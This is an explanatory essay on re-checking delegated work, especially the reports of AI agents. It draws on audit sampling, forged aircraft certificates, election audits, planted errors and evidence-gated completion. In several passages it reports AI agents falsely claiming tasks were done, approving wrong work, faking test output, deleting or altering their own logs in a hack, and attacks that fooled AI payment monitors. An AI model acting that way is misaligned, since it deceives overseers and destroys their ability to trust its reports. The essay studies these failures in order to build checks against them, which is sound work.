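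Even an accurate record can omit something important. Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, describe a company whose agent renews a cloud service. The provider sees a valid request, but not what the employee asked for or what limits the company had set. The company can send its log, but the company controls that log, and its account is the one the provider wants to check. Li and Xia point out that a valid signature doesn't prove that an event happened or that the evidence is complete. Their paper is a conceptual proposal and reports no experiments, but auditors also test separately whether recorded items exist and whether the records are complete.

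### AOG Technics: forged certificates for engine parts

Aviation has long relied on signed certificates for parts. When a manufacturer or repair shop releases an aircraft part, it issues a signed certificate identifying the part and its condition, which distributors pass on to the buyer. Mechanics can't tell by looking at a bolt whether the metal received the right heat treatment, so they often have to rely on the certificate.

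AOG Technics, a small distributor based in London, sold thousands of aircraft engine parts between 2019 and 2023, many of them with forged documents. The parts were for several types of engine, mainly CFM International's CFM56, which powers many Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. AOG's customers included airlines, repair shops and other parts suppliers, so a forged certificate could pass through several companies before anyone fitted the part.

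In June 2023, engineers at the maintenance division of TAP Air Portugal noticed that a damper, a small part that reduces vibration, looked older than its paperwork indicated. They asked Safran, the company named on the certificate, which replied that it was forged. The person who had supposedly signed it did not work there, and the order number didn't match the company's records.

Safran and GE soon found dozens of other forged certificates. In August, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) advised everyone with parts from AOG to follow TAP's example by contacting the organisation named on each certificate, asking whether it had issued the document, and setting the part aside if it had not. In every confirmed case, the named organisation had told EASA that neither the certificate nor the part came from it.

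Finding the parts was harder than exposing the certificates, because the manufacturers did not know what AOG had sold or to whom. CFM and its owners went to the High Court in London, which ordered AOG in September to hand over its sales documents. By October, the industry had traced AOG parts to 126 engines, less than 1% of the CFM56 engines in service. Several large airlines, including Delta, United, American and Southwest, had to take aircraft out of service to replace parts. Nobody has linked the parts to a crash. AOG's director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025.

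For more than four years, AOG's customers received certificates that looked right. Any of them could have checked with the manufacturer in a few minutes, just as EY could have checked with the bank in Singapore about Wirecard's money. But a company that handles thousands of parts a week has little reason to question one whose papers are in order. TAP's engineers asked the manufacturer because they had looked at the part itself and found that it didn't match its papers.

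Digital signatures would have made this fraud harder but not impossible. AOG could not have signed in Safran's name without Safran's key. But a signature covers only the contents of a file, so a dishonest distributor could still send a worn damper with a genuine certificate for a new one, unless the manufacturer marked every part in a way that is hard to copy. Whenever a digital record describes something outside the computer, someone has to confirm that the two belong together.

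### What a valid certificate can miss

A correct proof can still leave out a property that matters. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. Years earlier, other researchers had proved that its opening exchange keeps the encryption key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. Both claims remained true, but the proof had not covered when a device should install the key. The attack made a device install the same key a second time, which reset a counter and let the attackers decrypt messages without knowing the key.

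A worker who chooses what to prove may choose the wrong claim. The worker for service 14, for example, could easily have supplied a valid proof that the configuration file contained the new address. The recipient should therefore state the claim, or at least compare the worker's claim with the original request before looking at the proof.

Evidence can also belong to a different version of the work, like the health check that tested an old deployment. If the evidence includes a hash of the artefact that was checked, the recipient can detect the mismatch by comparing that hash with the hash of the artefact now in use.

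Some true answers have no known certificate that is easy to check. Suppose a worker has to plan a round trip that visits every data centre exactly once, using only certain routes. The worker can show such a trip if one exists, but if none exists, there is no known counterpart to the odd loop that would prove it quickly. According to *GraphTrials* (2024), the same problem appears to apply generally to NP-complete problems, a large class of hard problems. Certificates that do exist can be very long. In *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021), which deals with whether two graphs have the same structure, the proof is usually much larger than the graph.

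Most office work is even further from having a certificate. Tomašev and colleagues suggest dividing a task into smaller pieces until each has a precise test. In a market analysis, this works for the sums and quotations, but every piece can pass its test while the analysis overlooks the most important competitor. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended research, for example, requires either workers the delegator trusts or expensive supervision. Dividing the work can still save effort, because it leaves the expert only the parts that need judgement.

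Finally, a worker that can edit the records can make them support its report. According to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack*, investigations into the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents found that some had tried to delete or alter records of their actions. The software that runs an agent should therefore write the log and store it where the agent has no permission to change it. Each entry can include a hash of the one before, so that an entry changed later no longer matches the hash stored in the next. The recipient needs a copy of the latest hash kept separately from the log, because someone with full control of the log could otherwise change an entry and recalculate all the hashes after it.

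A log that nobody can edit may still record a worthless test. If the worker writes a script that prints "all tests passed" without running any, the log will accurately record that the script ran and what it printed. The recipient can rule this out by supplying the test or reading the script before accepting its result.

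## How much to re-check: sampling, incentives and planted errors

Querying the new database takes a minute per service, which is manageable for 20 services. A company whose agents file thousands of reports a week will not want to check them all, but it can check a random sample. The sample's usefulness depends on how common false reports are and how much harm one can do.

### What a clean sample shows

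Suppose a share p of a large number of reports is false. A report drawn at random is true with probability 1 − p, so n such reports are all true with probability (1 − p)^n. A manager who wants a 95% chance of drawing at least one false report needs to bring this down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

If 5% of reports are false, n is 58.4, so the manager has to check 59 reports. If 1% are false, the manager has to check 299. When errors are rare, n is approximately 3 divided by p. The total number of reports hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 59 checks tell the manager about as much about 5,000 reports as about five million.

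If all 59 reports turn out to be true, the manager can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of all reports are false. Any particular unchecked report could still be false, and among a million reports, a rate just under 5% would mean almost 50,000 false ones.

The formula also assumes that the check exposes every false report in the sample. If it catches only 80% of them, the manager has to replace p with 0.8p, and the sample grows from 59 to 74. Auditors distinguish sampling risk from nonsampling risk. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines sampling risk as the possibility that a sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion than testing every item would. An auditor can reduce it by checking more items. Nonsampling risk covers all audit risk that isn't due to sampling. According to the standard, an auditor may test every transaction and still miss a serious misstatement, for instance by using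 the wrong procedure. Reading all 20 configuration files would eliminate sampling risk but still miss the fault in service 14.

### One error among many

A random sample of five of the 20 services includes service 14 a quarter of the time. For a 95% chance of including it, the manager would have to check 19 of the 20. In a migration of 10,000 services, the same chance of finding a single bad one would take 9,500 checks.

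Sampling is therefore a good way to find out whether a process often goes wrong, but a poor way to find a single disastrous error. If three of 59 sampled reports are false, the manager knows something is wrong with the workers or their instructions and can check the rest. If the only false report concerns the invoices, the sample will probably miss it.

Auditors deal with this by giving larger items a greater chance of selection. In monetary-unit sampling, they draw individual dollars at random and examine the item each dollar belongs to, so a $50,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to be chosen as a $500 one. A manual from the software company SAS includes an example for travel expenses, which sorts claims into low, average and high groups, then samples a larger share of the higher groups and favours large claims within each group.

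The manager could use the expected damage in place of the dollar amount. Suppose an unnoticed failure would cost $500,000 for the invoice service and $10,000 for each of the other 19 services, or $690,000 in total. A single weighted draw picks the invoice service 72% of the time, compared with 5% if all services have the same chance. Three weighted draws include it 98% of the time. With so large a difference, the manager has little reason to leave checking the invoice service to chance. Auditors usually examine the largest items individually and sample from the rest.

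The weights can be wrong. Monetary-unit sampling works best for finding overstated amounts, because an item recorded at far less than its true value has little chance of being selected. Similarly, a service that the manager considers minor would get a low weight, even if the payroll turns out to depend on it.

### Auditing an election by hand

A risk-limiting audit, developed by the statistician Philip Stark, tests a machine-reported election result by checking a random sample of paper ballots. The audit continues until there is strong enough evidence that the reported winner won, or until people have counted every ballot by hand. Lindeman and Stark (2012) define the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit stops short of a full hand count if the reported winner actually lost. A 10% risk limit does not mean that the reported result has a 10% chance of being wrong.

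In November 2011, Merced County in California audited an election for mayor. The voting system reported 2,231 votes for Stan Thurston and 2,037 for Bill Blake, with the rest going to three other candidates. The auditors wanted to compare individual ballots with the machine's reading of them, but the system could not report how it had read each ballot. So the county scanned all 7,120 ballots, and Kai Wang, a doctoral student, interpreted the images with software he had written. He got the same winner, with a margin of 192 votes instead of 194. Because the two counts agreed on the winner, the auditors could check the official outcome by testing only Wang's readings. These went onto a public website before the audit began, so anyone could confirm that they weren't changed afterwards.

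For Blake to have drawn level, Wang's software would have had to misread a lot of ballots. The worst kind of error gives one of Blake's votes to Thurston, which changes the margin by two. Even if every error was of this kind, at least 96 ballots had to be wrong, or about 1.35% of the total. To have a 90% chance of drawing at least one of them, the auditors needed

n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.0135),

or about 170 ballots. Lindeman and Stark's own rule is slightly stricter because it also has to work when the sample contains some errors. If the auditors find none, they can stop after 4.8/m ballots, where m is the margin divided by the number of ballots. In Merced this was 178. The auditors allowed for one small error in each direction and drew 198, and every one matched Wang's reading. If they had found a vote for Blake that the software had given to Thurston, they would have needed about 260 more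 ballots, and a few such errors would have led towards a full count.

To choose the sample, the four people present each contributed two digits, and a published formula turned the resulting number into 198 ballot numbers. Nobody could control the selection alone, and any observer could repeat the calculation. A manager who samples reports can follow the same order of events by having workers file their reports before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise the workers will know which services to check carefully.

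Auditors who have no record of individual ballots can draw ballots and look at who got the votes. Suppose the reported winner has 60%. The auditors subtract one percentage point as a safety allowance and start with a score of 1. They multiply the score by 0.59/0.5, or 1.18, for every ballot for the winner, and by 0.41/0.5, or 0.82, for every valid ballot for somebody else. Each factor is the probability of drawing such a ballot if the winner had 59%, divided by the probability of drawing it in a tie. The audit stops once the score passes 9.9, but if the score falls below 0.011, all the ballots have to be counted. The quickest possible audit takes 14 ballots, all for the winner.

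This method needs a much larger sample in a close race. The table uses a risk limit of 10% and assumes two candidates and no invalid votes. The last column also assumes no errors in the sample.

| Winner's share | Expected sample without individual records | Sample when auditors can compare each ballot with a record |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 | 24 |
| 55% | 480 | 48 |
| 52% | 3,860 | 120 |

Halving the margin from 20 points to 10 quadruples the sample in the middle column but only doubles it in the last. A report that lists each result separately therefore takes fewer checks to audit than one that gives only a total. The size of the electorate matters little in either case. Lindeman and Stark calculate that checking about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots cast in California in 2008 could have confirmed Barack Obama's win there, because he had 61.1% of the vote.

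Such small samples are enough because the claim is only about who won, and many ballots would have to be misread to make it false. Similarly, a claim that at least 90% of a million records were copied correctly is false only if more than 100,000 are wrong. But a single bad service makes "20 of 20 complete" false, so all 20 need to be checked.

The audit also requires evidence that the paper ballots are complete and unaltered. Without it, Lindeman and Stark write, the audit "might be mere theater". Paperless machines cannot be audited this way, for the same reason that a worker's log is poor evidence if the worker can edit it.

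### Random checks as a deterrent

So far the workers' behaviour has not depended on the checks. People who know that somebody may check their work have a reason to be careful with all of it, including the part that nobody ends up checking. If c is the share of reports checked, d the detection probability, F the penalty and g what the worker gains from a false report, then a worker who weighs only money will report truthfully if

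c × d × F > g.

Suppose an electrician can save $400 by signing off the wiring in a flat without testing it. If the owner re-tests 10% of flats and a re-test reveals a problem 80% of the time, the chance of getting caught is 8%, so the penalty has to exceed $5,000 to deter the electrician from skipping the test. If the owner can't impose more than $1,000 because the electrician would walk away from a larger penalty, the owner has to re-test more than half of the flats.

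This only works on people who know or suspect that their report may be false. The worker for service 14 believed its own report, but a penalty could still have given a person in that position a reason to test the service first. Heavy penalties also give somebody who discovers a mistake after reporting more to lose by admitting it. A lower penalty for people who correct their own reports would reduce this problem.

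When checks are expensive, it also matters which reports to check. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers two parties who share a risky income that only one of them can observe, such as a business owner and an investor. The other party can pay to find out the true amount. If the owner's payment could vary without a check, the owner would always report whichever income required the smallest payment, so the payment has to be fixed when there is no check. The best arrangement with fixed rules looks like an ordinary loan. The investor does not check as long as the owner pays the agreed sum, and has the books examined if the owner claims to be unable to.

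The investor thus pays to verify only the reports that favour the person making them. In delegated work, those are the reports that say "done". The investor has few reports to check because bankruptcies are rare, but most workers say "done" most of the time, so checking every "done" would save almost no work compared with checking every report.

Townsend also showed that random verification can do better than a fixed rule. Take a business that earns either 100 or 40, and owes 50 in the good case and 20 in the bad one. If an owner who has earned 100 claims to have earned 40 and nobody checks, they keep 80 instead of 50. Suppose an owner caught doing this loses everything. An owner who cares only about the average result will be honest as long as

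50 ≥ (1 − π) × 80,

where π is the chance of a check. So the investor has to examine only 37.5% of the reports of low income. (For simplicity, this leaves out the cost of the examination.) A risk-averse owner, like the one in Townsend's model, would need even fewer checks. Townsend acknowledged that this result weakens his case for the fixed rule, and noted that bank inspections and tax audits are partly random in practice.

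### What a penalty means for an AI agent

The electrician fears a fine because they will still want the money tomorrow. An AI agent has no money to lose, and most agents carry nothing from one task to the next. A penalty might change an agent's reports in two different ways.

Within a single task, a threatened penalty is text in the agent's instructions. It may make the agent more careful, but the inequality above doesn't predict by how much, so the effect has to be measured for each model. Making the threatened fine ten times as large is no reason to expect that a tenth as many checks will be enough. Some of the benefit may also have little to do with the threat, because the warning can show the agent what counts as "done". A worker told that somebody will look for new invoices in the new database can run the same query before reporting.

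In training, the size of the penalty does matter, because it shapes how the model behaves later. Suppose a false "done" earns 1 point if it goes unnoticed and loses F points if a check catches it, while an honest "not finished" earns nothing. If the check catches a share q, a false "done" earns

(1 − q) − qF

on average. This is negative if q is greater than 1/(1 + F), so with a penalty of 1 the check has to catch more than half of false claims, and with a penalty of 9 more than a tenth.

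Such training may also teach the model to produce more of the false reports that the check can't detect, since these still earn the full point. Penalties also affect agents that are honestly unsure. If a true "done" earns 1 point, the penalty is 9 and the check catches every false claim, then saying "done" raises the expected score only when the work is more than 90% likely to be right. An agent that is 85% sure would score better by reporting that it hasn't finished. Whether that is good depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

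Checks on a deployed agent have no such effect unless the developer uses the results to train the next version. The company that runs the agent can still act on the results by giving it less work, checking it more often or switching to another model. Unlike the agent, the developer can lose money when this happens.

### Paying someone to check

A lead who checks workers' reports can neglect the checking as easily as a worker can neglect a task. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) asked how to motivate a checker when checking takes effort and nobody else sees what the checker sees.

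Rahman's example is Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without looking. If she pays the bonus when everything matches, he will report a match without looking. A fixed wage gives him no reason to lie or to count the money. Rahman suggests that Ann sometimes secretly take money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he doesn't, so he has to count the money to know what to report.

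In a more formal version, Robinson monitors a worker called Friday. The owner usually asks Friday to work, but occasionally and secretly tells him to be idle. Robinson gets paid only if his report matches what the owner told Friday. If Friday works with probability μ, Robinson receives 1/μ for correctly reporting work and 1/(1 − μ) for correctly reporting idleness. At μ = 0.9, that is 1.11 and 10. Suppose monitoring costs him an effort worth 1. If he monitors, he earns

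0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2

on average, or 1 after subtracting his effort. If he stays at home and always reports "working", he earns 0.9 × 1.11, which is also 1, and always reporting "idle" brings him the same. Slightly higher payments make monitoring the better choice.

The fewer violations the owner plants, the larger the reward for each discovery has to be. If Friday is idle 1% of the time, Robinson's reward for noticing is 100. Planted violations also reduce output, because Friday produces nothing while he is idle. Rahman suggests that the owner could avoid this loss by having Friday do something harmless that Robinson must notice, such as changing the colour of his socks. In the migration, the manager could have someone set up a disposable test service wrongly and see whether the lead reports it.

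Rahman acknowledges that the scheme fails if Friday tells Robinson what the owner has asked him to do. Longer chains of supervision have a similar weakness. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, considers guardians who watch one another and have no moral scruples. If any two neighbours in the chain can make a deal to avoid a punishment, monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. An orchestrator that passes messages between the workers and the lead would therefore be a poor choice to plant the errors. The manager should plant them without telling the workers or the lead.

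### Measuring a checker with planted errors

Planted errors also show how good a checker is, because the person who planted them knows how many there were, whereas nobody can count the real errors that everyone missed.

Airports do this on a large scale. In threat image projection, the system inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button and learns at once whether the image was planted. The planted images keep screeners alert and measure their performance. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images, which were inserted into 2.9% of bags and shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

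A screener's score on a handful of images is mostly luck. Buser and colleagues found that screeners had to see roughly 100 images before about 70% of the variation between their scores reflected real differences between them. When 2.9% of bags contain an image, a screener sees 100 images in about 3,400 bags. Later in the study, reaching 70% took up to 189 images, probably because most screeners by then scored so high that their results were hard to tell apart. The usual recommendation is that at least 80% of the variation should reflect real differences before a score is used to send an individual for retraining, and reaching that level took between 159 and 324 images.

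Programmers use the same idea to test their tests. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as "greater than" in place of "greater than or equal to", and runs the program's tests on every copy. If no test fails on a copy, the tests would also have missed a real mistake of that kind, and the programmer can see where a test is missing. Some changes don't affect what the program does, so no test can catch them, and the programmer has to exclude them when calculating the share of changes caught.

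A manager can estimate a checker's detection probability from the share of planted errors the checker catches. If the checker catches 30 out of 40, the estimate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 86%. With a larger sample, 300 out of 400, the interval would narrow to about 71% to 79%.

If 5% of the workers' reports in the migration are false, a check that catches 75% of them leaves a 22% chance that "20 of 20 complete" is wrong. At the low and high ends of the wider interval, the chance is 33% and 13%. Forty planted errors are enough to tell a useful checker from a useless one, but too few to estimate the risk precisely.

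The same result gives an estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose the checker also found 12 real errors during the test. If it catches 75% of real errors too, there were about 16, so about four remain. Allowing for the uncertainty in the 75% alone, the number remaining could be from two to eight.

### Are planted errors like real ones?

These estimates all assume that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. They may be easier, or the checker may recognise them as plants. If so, the checker's score will be too high, and the checker may learn to look for signs of planting instead of errors. This problem came up early in airport screening, where Monichetti and Snyder (2000) planned an experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration to test whether projected threats were as realistic as actual ones (*Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*).

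Screeners have since reported that they sometimes spot planted images because the images look artificial. A bomb may lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray, for example, or seem to pass through the heel of a shoe. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested how much these flaws help screeners. They had 83 professional screeners search a set of images that included 600 planted threats from a real airport, which other screeners had already rated for realism. Threats at an odd angle were easier to detect, but those that seemed to pass through other objects were not. About one image in six had an odd angle. The researchers estimate that without odd angles, screeners at that airport would have missed 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%.

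That effect is small, although it comes from a statistical model of existing images, not an experiment that changed the angles. The choice of bag caused a much larger distortion. The system often put threats into nearly empty bags or among loose items in a tray, where a terrorist would be unlikely to hide one. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out these simple images, the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower. Fuller bags would also make the images look more natural, because artefacts appeared in 6% of images with at least medium complexity, compared with 24% of all images.

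In covert tests, someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items in the 1,184 covert tests in Buser and colleagues' data, a lower rate than for the projected images. But screeners who did better on the projected images also did better in the covert tests, with a one standard deviation higher image score associated with almost 50% higher odds of success. The scores are therefore a better guide to who is a good screener than to how many real weapons get through.

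Mutation testing faces the same objection, because programmers' mistakes are often more complicated than a swapped symbol. In 2014, René Just and colleagues compared artificial changes with 357 real faults in five open-source programs. For 73% of the real faults, the tests that exposed them also caught artificial changes that the earlier tests had missed. The usual kinds of artificial change were no substitute for the other 27%.

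A manager can make planted errors more realistic by copying real ones. Once somebody has discovered the fault in service 14, the manager can set up another service with the same fault and see whether the lead notices. A few of these harder tests can show how far to trust the score from many easy ones. Even an unrealistic test is informative if the lead fails it, because a lead that misses obvious errors is unlikely to find subtle ones.

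Planting errors also has risks. Buser and colleagues warn that if a screener flags a bag and the system reports that it contains no planted image, the screener may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. A lead used to drills could dismiss a real fault in the same way, so it should have to investigate every fault until someone confirms that the fault was planted. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them afterwards, because a wrong address that the manager plants and leaves in a working service is a real fault.

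## Building re-checking into systems of AI agents

Whoever sets up a system of AI agents has to decide who will check what before the work starts, because agents left to organise their own checking often do it badly. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues examined more than 200 runs of seven multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types, a classification they call MAST. Three of the types concern verification: agents stopped too early, checked incompletely or not at all, or approved work that was wrong. The paper's main chart attributes 21% of failures to these three types, but another chart attributes 31%, so the share is only a rough guide.

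Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair some of the systems. They highlight a 15.6% gain for ChatDev, a simulated software company that had solved only a third of its tasks. Their repairs changed the agents' roles and the structure of the systems, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of extra checking. They concluded that simple fixes would not make such systems reliable.

The failure rates in that study come from GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now old, but newer models still have problems with verification. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same classification to its own agents and attributed 23.5% of failures to verification. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents wrongly approved something in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Part of the gap between failed and successful runs is unavoidable, because any approval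 of the final result in a failed run is a wrong approval. The 50% is more surprising, because it means many runs succeeded despite a bad check. A manager who looks only at successful runs could easily conclude that the checks work.

### Which controls would have reached the errors

For each of their 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues recorded which controls would have had access to the error and could have acted on it, and which of these was the most direct. The table shows seven of the 11 controls they considered.

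| Control | Would have reached the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads evidence the worker did not use | 74% | 11 runs |
| A task contract fixed before the work starts | 67% | 17 runs |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 runs |
| A rule for stopping when work stalls | 40% | 14 runs |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
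| Human review | 33% | 0 runs |
| Tests | 21% | 8 runs |

These are judgements Claude made after reading how each run had failed. Nobody ran the agents again with the controls in place. A judge given the evidence might still have missed the error, as the agents in these runs usually did. The 43% for checking the environment may also be too low for work like the migration, because the failed runs mostly involved answering questions and writing code in isolated workspaces, whereas the migration consists of changes to the environment.

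The ranking is still a reasonable starting point for the migration. No single control addressed every error, and the top three guard against different problems. A contract helps when agents work on the wrong task, a judge helps when they ignore evidence they already have, and checking the environment helps when nobody has collected the evidence.

### Acceptance conditions before the work

The manager first decides what must be true of a service before it counts as moved. For the invoice service, a test invoice issued after the move must appear in the new database, and the service must have no connection to the old one. The orchestrator passes these conditions to the workers unchanged.

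The wording also has to stay intact when work is delegated. In ten of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the managing agent gave its team a garbled task or a different one, so the agents never saw the real question. The checker in the migration should therefore get the conditions directly from the manager.

A worker also needs to know what to hand back. Teaching slides from UT Austin, which credit Anthropic for the idea, describe a delegation prompt as a contract with four fields: objective, output, tools and boundaries. In the slides' example, an agent must find out why a PDF of a schedule is out of date. It must return the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one minimal fix. It must stop after one testable cause or 12 minutes. With a contract like this, the worker for service 14 would know from the start that it must return a query result to the orchestrator.

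Someone should run each test once before the migration, when it should fail. If the query for the test invoice already succeeds, it is probably searching the wrong place. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) describes a strict version of this rule on a platform where AI agents build and repair software. The team reintroduces the fault that each check is supposed to catch and deletes any check it cannot make fail. It deleted two for this reason.

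### Artefacts that the orchestrator can open

Workers then do the task and store the changed configuration, the output of each command and the results of any tests. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) recommends that workers write their outputs to files and pass on a reference, so that details don't get lost as one agent retells another's findings. The orchestrator can still work from a short message, which keeps delegation efficient, and open the full result when it needs to.

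This advice comes from a company's experience with its own product, but other research shows what can happen without such access. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that worked one after another to estimate a probability. In one case, the strict sequence gave the later agents no opportunity to verify that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and they committed to a confident figure anyway.

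Stored files help only if the workers can't alter them afterwards and someone opens them. For the migration, the orchestrator's instructions should list which file to open for each condition, because agents often ignore evidence they haven't been told to use.

### A report that says what remains unverified

Yang and colleagues propose that a report should name the version of the work it refers to, the conditions the agent tested, the record that supports the claim and anything that remains unverified. The worker for service 14 might return this:

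| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Configuration file, revision 212 |
| Tested | The file contains the new address (read at 13:50) |
| Record | Output of the command, in the shared folder |
| Not verified | Whether the running service writes to the new database |

The worker has done no more than before, but the orchestrator can see from the last line exactly what to check. The report is also harder to shorten to "done", because software can compare its fields with the manager's conditions and find the missing one.

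The version lets the software detect when a test is out of date. If another worker edits the configuration at 14:10, the test from 13:50 no longer counts, and the software should request a new one.

An agent could protect itself by marking everything as unverified, so Yang and colleagues suggest evaluating agents on three reports about the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. The agent should get the same credit for the task in all three cases, but only the accurate report should score well as a report. In one of their cases, an agent said it had added an explanatory label in seven places, but it had missed one. A good correction would keep the other six and flag the missing one, because withdrawing the whole claim would discard real progress. Nobody has yet tested whether reports in this form lead recipients to make better decisions.

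### A checker that queries the database itself

The checker is a new agent that has not seen the worker's conversation. It receives the manager's conditions, the name of the service and permission to read both databases. It issues the test invoice through the service's normal interface, looks for it in the new database and lists the programs still connected to the old one. It opens the worker's report only after these checks, so the report can't influence where it looks.

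A checker that read only the worker's files could approve service 14, because those files all concern the configuration. Wang and colleagues cite a study that tested what happens when AI monitors that approve payments rely on the same source. Every attack that reliably fooled the monitors used evidence they shared. A rule that counted independent sources was as safe as the best rule that counted the monitors' votes, but it blocked 0.9% of correct payments instead of 7.4%. Three checkers that read the same configuration file should likewise count as one.

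Shaikh and colleagues found a similar benefit in starting the whole system and using it as a customer would, which caught three faults that every other check had missed. In one, the program built without errors and contained a complete visual design, but the build never turned the design into a usable form, so users would have seen a bare page.

### No evidence, no completion

The checker's result has no effect if the orchestrator can report "20 of 20 complete" without it. Evidence-gated completion prevents this by counting a task as complete only when specified evidence has been produced and verified. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* that the software running the agents should enforce this requirement, so that no agent can close a task by writing that it has finished.

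They distinguish hard evidence from soft evidence. Evidence is hard if a fixed, repeatable procedure can test it without access to the agent's reasoning, for instance by rerunning a test suite or looking up a citation. It is soft if its value depends on whether the text a model wrote is correct.

| Evidence for service 14 | Kind | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's explanation of why the move succeeded | Soft | What the worker claims |
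| A second agent's approval after reading that explanation | Soft | That the explanation seemed convincing |
| The changed configuration file | Hard | That the file contains the new address |
| The test invoice in the new database | Hard | That the running service writes to the new database |

The third row shows the limit of this distinction. The configuration file is hard evidence for the wrong claim, and a gate that required it would have let service 14 through. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that hard evidence is not necessarily correct and that a gate is unreliable if its test is. They also cite a study in which 7.8% of seemingly correct software patches failed when researchers ran the developers' full test suite instead of only the tests that the change had touched.

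For a software patch, they would require four entries in the agent's log: the change to the file, the command that ran the tests, the tests' result, and the commit that ties the change to that result. The software would reject the patch if any entry were missing. For open-ended work with no such standard, they suggest letting the work proceed without this check and asking a person to approve any step that has consequences, such as sending the finished text to a client.

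Many products already collect this evidence without requiring it. Ng and colleagues reviewed public documentation for 12 agent systems and found that 11 capture tool output and nine capture file changes, but only two have a gate of this kind. One is GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which largely relies on the developer's own tests, and the other is a benchmark. The remaining ten mostly leave the user to look at the evidence.

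The researchers also collected 32 cases, one of them disputed, in which an AI system had falsely claimed that its work was correct or complete, and identified the simplest check that would have exposed each. Looking up a citation would have been enough in eight cases, capturing a log in eight, running a test in seven, and checking the state of an outside system in three. The cases show that a simple check existed, but the researchers chose each one knowing what had gone wrong, and a manager might not have thought of it beforehand. This is a position paper, and the researchers did not compare agents with and without gates.

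### Sending work back and correcting the records

If the test invoice does not appear, the software reopens the task and returns it to the worker with the checker's result. The result should include what the checker observed ("the invoice went to the old database"), not only that the check failed, or the worker may edit the same file again.

The task also has to go to the right agent. On the platform that Shaikh and colleagues studied, a fault in two components once led the system to reopen five, because it reopened every component with tests for the affected feature. The agents responsible for the three sound components then damaged working code. In another incident, the repair instructions named only files that the agents could not change. The agents took 943 turns over 71 minutes and spent almost half of those turns reading and searching for a cause that the platform had already worked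 out and thrown away.

Repeating a task can also do damage. If the worker copies the invoices a second time, customers may get two bills. In 56 to 74% of episodes in a benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, leading models repeated a write that was still in progress or that had reached them twice. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label on each write that lets the database recognise and ignore a repeat. In that benchmark, putting a key on every write cut the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%.

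After the service is repaired, the tracker may still list the earlier, false "moved", and the backup schedule may already rely on it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) has a separate category for "detection without consequence". To correct everything that repeated the claim, the software needs a record of where the claim went. Wang and colleagues propose that agents store every fact with its source, version and time, along with the conclusions that depend on it. When the source turns out to be wrong, the software can mark those conclusions as invalid. For service 14, it would reopen the tracker entry, change the lead's "five" to "four" and alert whoever took the old database off the backup schedule.

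A smaller case from Yang and colleagues shows the same thing. When the user challenged the agent that had counted 14 to-do files instead of ten, the agent recounted them and corrected the number in the project's status file. The correction then went into a pull request, and the user downloaded the updated version. If the agent had only apologised in the conversation, the next agent would have read the wrong count in the status file.

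Finally, the system has to limit how often a task can go back. One agent on the platform in *Agent Mesh* made the same tool call 54 times in 11 minutes. Every call succeeded, so no alarm based on errors could go off, and a person had to stop the agent. The platform's rule for detecting a lack of progress then stopped agents that were close to finishing, because it was based on the name of the failing check, which stayed the same even as the agent fixed one defect after another. One run that had completed six of six components ended with three. In the migration, the software could count the conditions that still fail and call in a person if that number hasn't fallen after two attempts.

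### Irreversible steps

A gate on completion comes too late for some actions. If an agent deletes the old database and then provides no evidence that the migration succeeded, the gate will correctly reject the task, but the data will be gone. Ng and colleagues therefore combine these gates with preventive controls, such as requiring an agent to get permission before it acts.

In the migration, the workers have no permission to delete anything from the old database. After all 20 services have passed their individual checks, the manager runs the ten-minute test with the old database blocked. If nothing breaks, the company makes the old database read-only, keeps a backup, and deletes it only after the month-end programs have run. Each step is a stronger check than the one before, and the company can undo every step except the deletion.

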